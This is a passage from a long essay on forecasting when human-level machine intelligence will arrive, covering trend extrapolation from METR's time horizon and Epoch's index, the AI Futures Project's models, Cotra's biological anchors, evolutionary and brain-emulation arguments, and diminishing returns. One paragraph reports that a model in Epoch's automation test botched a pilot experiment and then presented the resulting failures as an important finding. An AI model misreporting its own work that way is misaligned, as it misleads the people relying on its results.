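With seven years of data, more than 90% of the forecast variance comes from not knowing the slope. Transistor costs fell so quickly that a 1,100-fold error in the forecast equals 14 years of the trend, or about 23 years after Farmer and Lafond's corrections for short records and runs of good years. So a forecaster who knew what transistor cost a human-level machine required, and who was right that the process would continue unchanged, could use seven years of data to date an arrival near 2100 to within a couple of decades.

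A forecast to 2100 assumes that the process will continue unchanged, which is a large assumption. The forecast reaches almost four times as far as the longest hindcast, and at the longer horizons in the tests, progress was somewhat slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond had also excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They selected these using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They also note that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The formula does not account for physical limits. It projects that transistors will become 10¹⁶ times cheaper over 74 years, although their smallest parts are already only tens of atoms across.

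Forecasting three years ahead from seven years of data gives an error of about 2*K*, compared with 29*K* for the longer forecast. Several AI trends reach plausible thresholds within a few years, so the smaller error may be the relevant one for them.

### Leaps and ceilings

A random walk with modest yearly shocks makes sudden leaps unlikely. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such leaps in 38 technological trends and counted a leap as large if it delivered at least a century's worth of progress at once, measured at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable delivered about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of messages. The investigation found that 32% of the trends had at least one leap that was both large and clearly outside the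 earlier pattern.

AI Impacts had picked these trends because they looked likely to contain leaps, so 32% is a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts 12 big leaps in 50 technologies. If a stricter definition kept a third of those, as its author supposes, the share would be 8%. Even in AI Impacts' sample, a trend had only about one large, clear leap per thousand years of data, or a 7% chance of one over the 74 years to 2100. The sample included two AI trends, image recognition from 2010 to 2012 and computer chess from 1984 to 2018, and neither contained a leap as large as ten years of progress.

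Changes in a trend's slope seem more important for a long forecast because their effect accumulates. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a discovery in 1987. European book production had been doubling every 104 years, but doubled every 43 years after the invention of the printing press.

A trend can also flatten. Many quantities follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, in which

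growth rate of *y* = *k* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Early data therefore reveal *k* but next to nothing about *L*. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct a family of S-curves that coincide perfectly until each is halfway to its own ceiling, so that even unlimited early data without any noise could not distinguish a low ceiling from one ten times higher.

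People who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to mistakenly place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have since repeatedly announced that a peak was imminent while production kept rising. If an S-curve fitted to AI scores shows that progress is about to level off, the result probably reflects this bias. Data with no visible bend also provide very little evidence about where the ceiling is. A ceiling would prevent human-level machine intelligence only if it were below the human level, and the curve provides no evidence of whether it is.

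### METR's time horizon

The best-known AI trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first has people with relevant expertise attempt each task, nearly all of which involve software, and times them. It pays them extra for speed or success. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours, as *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. An AI system then attempts the same tasks with no time limit. Systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

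probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)^*b*)

where *T* is the task's length, *H* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *T* equals *H*, the probability is one half.

The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI runs, and the AI fails at half the tasks of that length. If Huxiu's two figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, lie on one such curve, *b* is about 0.6 and Astra's horizon at 90% success is only about 18 minutes.

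GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes, and METR estimated that the horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured recent models. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the fit.

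| Models included | Original tasks | Larger task set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At 196 days per doubling, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year. At 89 days it grows 17-fold.

Part of this speed-up could come from measuring difficulty by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 entered the easier range in 2023, with a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and later models passed through it quickly. But this can't explain the growth beyond 30 minutes. On METR's newer scale,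 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, a doubling every three to four months.

Errors in the human timings should have only a modest effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no person had finished. The estimated horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. If all the timings are too short by the same factor, the trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by about five months. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler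 did not have the data to check this.

The latest measurements are very imprecise because the best models can complete nearly all the tasks. The larger set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low. Yet Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 Astra, released seven months after Opus 4.6, is also 12 hours, whereas a four-month doubling time would have predicted about 40. With intervals this wide, the two measurements can't establish whether growth slowed, paused or continued.

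METR responded with a new set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding success on tasks that a computer can check, which is hard to do for work such as choosing a research direction. The time horizon is therefore measured mostly on the kind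 of work in which AI improves fastest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can rarely track AI progress for long. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best systems score close to the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer measure further progress. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's ability, so the index can compare old and new systems even if they never took the same test.

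Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the index found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Recent progress has been faster. In August, forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. This 13-point rise took three months, compared with about 11 months at the earlier rate. However, two strong releases in a row are weak evidence of a faster trend, and Sandberg's point about bends applies equally to upward ones.

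The index covers more kinds of work than METR's software tasks, but its units are harder to interpret. Most people have a sense of how much work a 12-hour horizon represents, while a score of 174 has meaning only in relation to other scores.

### Which value means human level

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend to an arrival date only by knowing which value on the scale corresponds to human-level machine intelligence. Suppose the time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and the required horizon is one of three lengths of working time, with 2,000 hours in a working year.

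| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
| A 30-year career (60,000 hours) | 12.3 | 2030 | 2033 |

The longest requirement is 360 times the shortest, yet all the dates fall within about six years. Because growth is exponential, a badly chosen threshold changes the forecast date only slightly. If one of these horizons did mean human level, the probability of arrival by 2100 would depend very little on which one it was and almost entirely on whether the trend lasted a few more years.

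Perhaps no time horizon corresponds to human-level machine intelligence. A machine that could do everything people can do, however long the task, would have no finite horizon, so the trend line would have to bend upwards to infinity to reach it. A model could also reach a one-year horizon on well-defined software projects and still be unable to run a small office.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability cannot be measured in equal units. To judge whether AI is improving exponentially, a forecaster needs a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can usually rank two systems, but a small gain in score may represent a huge gain in ability or almost none. If Lewis is right, the straightness that leads forecasters to extend a trend line depends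 partly on the axis they chose.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent and badly for tasks that it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. It doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, which by 2025 were among the main uses of AI. Someone extrapolating in 2016 would have had no trend to extend for these tasks. Lewis's argument makes the trend forecasts less certain in both directions, whereas Erdil's suggests that their predicted dates have tended to be too late.

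Epoch AI has tried to measure directly how benchmark performance differs from performance on the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But for every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. Astra ran one pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

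Astra had by then solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, so an AI can clearly score very high on a benchmark and still fail at ordinary office work. It is harder to tell how far away success is, because a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The requirements it misses may be the difficult ones. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always look unautomated.

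### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to avoid the threshold problem by predicting a narrower event, the arrival of an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's model projects effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder would need.

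Until the summer of 2026 this estimate came from METR's time horizon, and the forecasters had to guess the horizon an Automated Coder would require. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much such guesses matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, lowered the required horizon from three years of work to one, at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with data on new models, these changes moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

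In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to anchor the model. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the excess over 1.

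A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, an excess over 1 that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings and so about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

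| Change to the inputs | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Required uplift of 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

Nobody knows the current uplift very well. A METR study measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR suspected that this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees put it at about 4. Seven months earlier, the same surveys had given 1.25, which would mean that the excess over 1 was doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months, because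 the survey coincided with an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo settled on five months after giving some weight to other researchers' impressions. The required uplift is also a guess, but raising it from 20 to 100 delays the forecast by only a year. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it affects every doubling still to come.

Kokotajlo took the close agreement between the dates from his time horizon, uplift and revenue methods as a reason for more confidence. It seems a fairly weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and each extends the same few years of rapid progress. All of the dates also assume that companies advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody independent has validated the influential models of this kind.

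In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as a system that an AI company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

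The simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the old model's runs that match the 1.7 figure, which is questionable because the same figure is evidence that the model was wrong. The result also depends on one estimate for one company. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, the model was not badly wrong in August and there is much less reason to bring the dates forward.

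### From automated coding to human-level intelligence

An Automated Coder would fall far short of human-level machine intelligence. Programming is unusually easy to automate because a computer can run the code and check whether it works, which gives a clear training signal. A company could prefer AI to all of its programmers and still need people to decide which experiments to run, judge the results and deal with customers. The tests of judgement in METR's November update and in Epoch's offices suggest that AI is weaker at such work.

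The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The argument for a short gap between the two milestones is that automated programmers and researchers would speed up AI research. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that the later milestone would arrive before 2028. But faster programming doesn't shorten some steps in research, such as training runs that take months. In August, Halstead had allowed for unknown delays of this kind by setting a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

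Even that milestone excludes physical work, which the surveys' definition of HLMI includes. METR's horizon and the coding uplift don't measure tasks such as plumbing or surgery, and extending them won't change that. Erdil observes that robotics has no good benchmarks either. If it did, current systems would score so poorly that a linear extrapolation might not reach the human level for decades or even centuries, and he thinks such a forecast would be worthless. For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, he prefers to start from the human brain, which can do them, and estimate how much computation it needs.

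## Arguments from brains, evolution and computing requirements

Erdil prefers to start from the brain, as others have long done. They have tried to infer whether a machine could match the brain, and when, from the brain's existence, evolution and computing power. In most of these structural arguments, the premise that determines the date has the least evidence.

### The existence proof

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument in three premises:

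1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive before long, unless what Chalmers calls a defeater, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban, stops people from using their capacity to build it.

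Everything biologists know about other organs supports the first premise. Anyone who rejects it would have to hold that nonphysical processes steer the brain, and Chalmers sees little evidence for that, even though he has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that brains depend on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might still understand nothing. He may be right, but the usual definitions of human-level machine intelligence require only performance. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, adds that brains are numerous and don't seem to need rare materials, so it should eventually be possible to replicate the important parts of what they do.

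The argument's only reference to timing is the phrase "before long" in its second premise. Chalmers takes this to mean "within centuries". He also put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (by 2040), but neither estimate follows from the argument. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain to birds, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aeroplane. But people had watched birds throughout history without being able to predict from them that powered flight would arrive in 1903.

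So the existence proof mainly affects the long-run forecast. It makes it very unlikely that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, but leaves open whether it will arrive in 2040 or 2400.

### Evolution and the luck of observers

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning or understanding, which may be evidence that intelligence isn't very hard to find and that engineers, who can plan, should find it faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a gap in this reasoning. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't infer from our own evolution whether luck was involved.

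Whether this objection succeeds depends on an unsettled problem in probability. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and ten people will exist if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour possibilities in proportion to the number of people who exist in them. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it makes the odds even.

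The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers like us would exist if it did. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption would still favour this view if the opposing evidence were a trillion trillion times stronger. That seems to me a reason to distrust the assumption, though its defenders accept such results.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, forecasters need evidence that our own existence doesn't guarantee, and convergent evolution provides some. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. But all these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and so might have required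 extraordinary luck. No other surviving species reached the human level either, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this evidence should still raise our confidence in human-level AI, because it rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

AI research has since produced evidence without this selection problem. People would have existed to ask the question even if neural networks could not solve research-level mathematics, so the networks' success is evidence about how hard such abilities are to find.

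A more literal version of the argument is that we could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons have been alive at any time, and that simulating a billion years of them in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Their least demanding neuron model gives 10³⁴ at the low end, so the range should probably start there.) The fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁶. They assumed that commodity computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, and at that rate a century of progress would reach only 10³¹. Engineers could skip much of the work, since much of evolution went into things other than intelligence, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With that much uncertainty, the calculation gives an upper limit on the effort required but very little information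 about the date.

### Copying a brain

The brain is an existence proof for intelligence, and whole brain emulation would copy it in software. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that divides the task into three parts: scanning a brain in enough detail, using software to convert the scan into a working model of every neuron and connection, and running the model on a computer. Because this wouldn't require a theory of intelligence, forecasters treat emulation as a fallback in case AI research fails.

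Some of these requirements are much closer to being met than others. The roadmap estimated that running the model would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simple spiking neurons are enough, and about 10²² if the model must include each cell's electrical behaviour in detail. Supercomputers passed the first figure in 2022. Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many.

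Turning a brain scan into a working model may be the hardest step in emulation. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but decades later nobody had a simulation that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists thought the optimistic dates for emulation were too early.

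Brain emulation still raises the overall probability of human-level machine intelligence, because it could succeed if ordinary AI research fails. If a forecaster gave ordinary AI research a 60% chance of success by 2100 and emulation an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%. But the two are unlikely to be independent. A war or a ban could stop both, and successful AI would speed up neuroscience, so emulation is most likely to work when AI research has already succeeded. Emulation therefore probably adds less than eight percentage points to the 60%.

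### Matching the brain's speed

Moravec combined brain estimates with hardware trends long before Muehlhauser reviewed the method in 2016. In 1998 he started with the retina, whose job engineers understood fairly well. He judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he multiplied and rounded up to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in 2005 and predicted human-level AI by 2030. He expected the software to come from studying the brain.

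Chalmers rejected hardware extrapolation as a guide because he thought the main bottleneck was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. The supercomputer in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison supports his view, because in 2012 it already ran at the speed Kurzweil estimated for the brain, and nobody knew how to make it think.

A second problem is that the brain's speed can be used to estimate how much computation a mind needs to run, but not how much it needs to learn. A newborn's brain runs at a similar speed to an adult's but lacks an adult's skills. Modern AI systems also have to learn, by adjusting billions of internal numbers during training, and training takes vastly more computation than answering one question.

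### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone would be able and willing to pay to train a transformative model. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, bases the forecast on an estimate of how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020.

She began with an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Cotra's central guess for a transformative model was ten times higher, because she expected early human designs to be less efficient than evolution's. For most of her scenarios, the cost of training can then be written as

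training computation = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *F* is the computation needed for one second's worth of thinking, *D* is the number of examples the model must learn from, and *H* is the length of each example in seconds. *H* matters because some skills give feedback at once and others take months. A model learns whether it guessed the next word correctly straight away, but a business plan takes much longer to judge. With round numbers close to Cotra's, *F* is 10¹⁶ and *D* is 10¹⁵. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10³¹ operations. If each lasts twelve days, or about 10⁶ seconds, it takes 10³⁷.

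Nobody knew which case applied, so Cotra spread her probability over six "anchors".

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation comparable to what a brain does while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples lasting from a second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
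| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems did over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The anchors ranged from about 10²⁴ operations for an unadjusted human lifetime to about 10⁴¹ for evolution, and the middle of the combined distribution was around 10³⁵.

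Three trends determine how much of this range is affordable in a given year. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that the price would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of US output. She set limits on how far hardware and algorithms could improve.

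Over the thirty years to 2050, for example, the price of computation halves 12 times, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. If US output is $50 trillion by then, the largest project can spend $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10³² operations. Better algorithms also halve the computation required 12 times, so this is equivalent to about 8 × 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms, a little above the middle of her distribution. The probability of arrival by 2050 is the share of the distribution below that amount, or around one half.

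Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* summarises the framework's output as a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was close to 2050. The probability stays well below 100% because some of the computing requirements Cotra considered possible would still be unaffordable in 2100. Karnofsky found the framework more informative than any other, but after weighing it with other evidence he put the probability by 2100 at only about two-thirds.

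In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave a 35% probability of it arriving by 2036. She had decided that an AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, which is an easier target. She had also become more confident that training on short examples would be enough, and had seen large models keep improving with scale. This ten-year change within two years shows how much the date depended on inputs that only judgement could supply, though it doesn't show that the first forecast was careless.

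### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (December 2021). He argued that the computation a task requires depends on the algorithm, and that an artificial mind will not use the brain's. A brain uses about 20 watts, he said, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the brain's operations per second were no better a guide, because machines differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use power. He also objected to the word "anchor", since the six requirements differ by many orders of magnitude and the forecast therefore depends mostly on the weights the researcher gives them.

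Karnofsky replied that he used the framework as a rough bound, not to find the exact date. If training a very large model by known methods would eventually work, and the necessary computation will become affordable this century, a cleverer algorithm could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky expected arrival to be earlier than Cotra did, so his objection is not a reason to expect a later date.

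Karnofsky's reply is good but limited. It makes the framework more useful for 2100 than for 2040, since a latest date for arrival remains valid even if human-level machines arrive much earlier. But the reply assumes that brute force would work at some affordable scale, and the brain can't establish that. Human-level intelligence might require something that no amount of extra training supplies.

### Computation and algorithms since 2020

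Six years of training runs provide a test. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, partly in response to a proposal from OpenAI. He reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

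Cotra's assumptions imply that the largest run in 2026 would use about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Most of these models used less than a seventh of that, but better algorithms more than made up for the difference. Her model assumed that algorithms would improve about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on a single scale, estimates gains of about sixfold a year, while an earlier estimate from Epoch AI had the computation needed for a given level of performance halving every eight months.

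| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain, 2020 to 2026 | 10²⁶ operations in 2020 terms | Year in which Cotra's assumptions reach that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | About 500-fold | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| Sixfold a year | About 47,000-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2034 |

Measured this way, AI in 2026 is three to eight years ahead of her schedule. The calculation applies rates measured over shorter or earlier periods to all six years, so the upper figure in particular may be too high. Recent training runs are also evidence against the lowest estimates of the computation required. An unadjusted human lifetime of computation is 10²⁴ operations, and companies have trained models with a hundred times that without producing a machine that could replace people at all their work. But ruling out the lifetime anchor removes only 5% of Cotra's distribution, so the faster schedule changes the forecast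 more.

The length of the training examples has turned out to matter less than Cotra feared in 2020. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pre-training, in which a model mostly learns to predict text, at 90% to 99% of all training computation when officials were drafting the EU's AI Act. Companies have since shifted more of that computation to later stages, including practice on whole tasks. Even so, models now complete some software tasks that take a person many hours, after far less total training computation than the medium and long horizons seemed to require. This supports Cotra's revision, at least for work that a computer can check.

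Kaplan's data also support part of Yudkowsky's objection. Pre-training is usually measured by the loss, or how badly a model predicts text, which falls predictably with more computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The comparison between companies is rough, but the one within the Claude series is enough to show that models with similar pre-training loss can differ in capability.

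Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a newer kind of requirement forecast, uses loss rather than the brain to estimate how much training a language model would need before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's over a given length. It then projects trends in algorithms, investment and hardware much as Cotra did. If reinforcement learning can raise ability at the same loss, the estimate is closer to an upper bound on the training required than to a threshold that must be reached.

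Computation still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments. The figure of 10²⁶ applies to most Claude models, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the strongest could have used more. Many algorithms also help only at large scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, has a bigger advantage over its predecessor the more computation a company uses. Some of the gain that researchers credit to algorithms therefore comes from running them with more computation.

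This matters most if growth in computation slows. Suppose computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, together multiplying effective compute by 27. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, nearly half of the yearly progress, measured in doublings, would disappear. The loss would be larger if algorithmic progress depended on computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models that dependence by having investment in computation also drive algorithmic progress, so that a slowdown in computation slows algorithmic progress too.

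### Diminishing returns and physical limits

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a careful case for expecting progress to slow in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies increased their research effort enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity.

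Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computation have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

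Thorstad directs these arguments against the claim that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and many of his points are much weaker as objections to AI reaching that level. For example, diminishing returns that compound over many rounds of self-improvement could prevent a thousandfold increase in intelligence without preventing a model that can already do much of a programmer's job from learning to do the rest.

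His point about linear gains does apply to arrival, because spending can't keep growing exponentially for long. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run and tripled the amount each year would reach 1% of US output, about $300 billion, in a little over five years. Larger runs also require more chip factories, power stations and transmission lines. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. Such a run would be some 2,000 times larger than one of 10²⁶ operations, but repeating that increase in the 2030s would be much harder. High-quality human text is also finite, although companies can generate training data and let models learn from practice.

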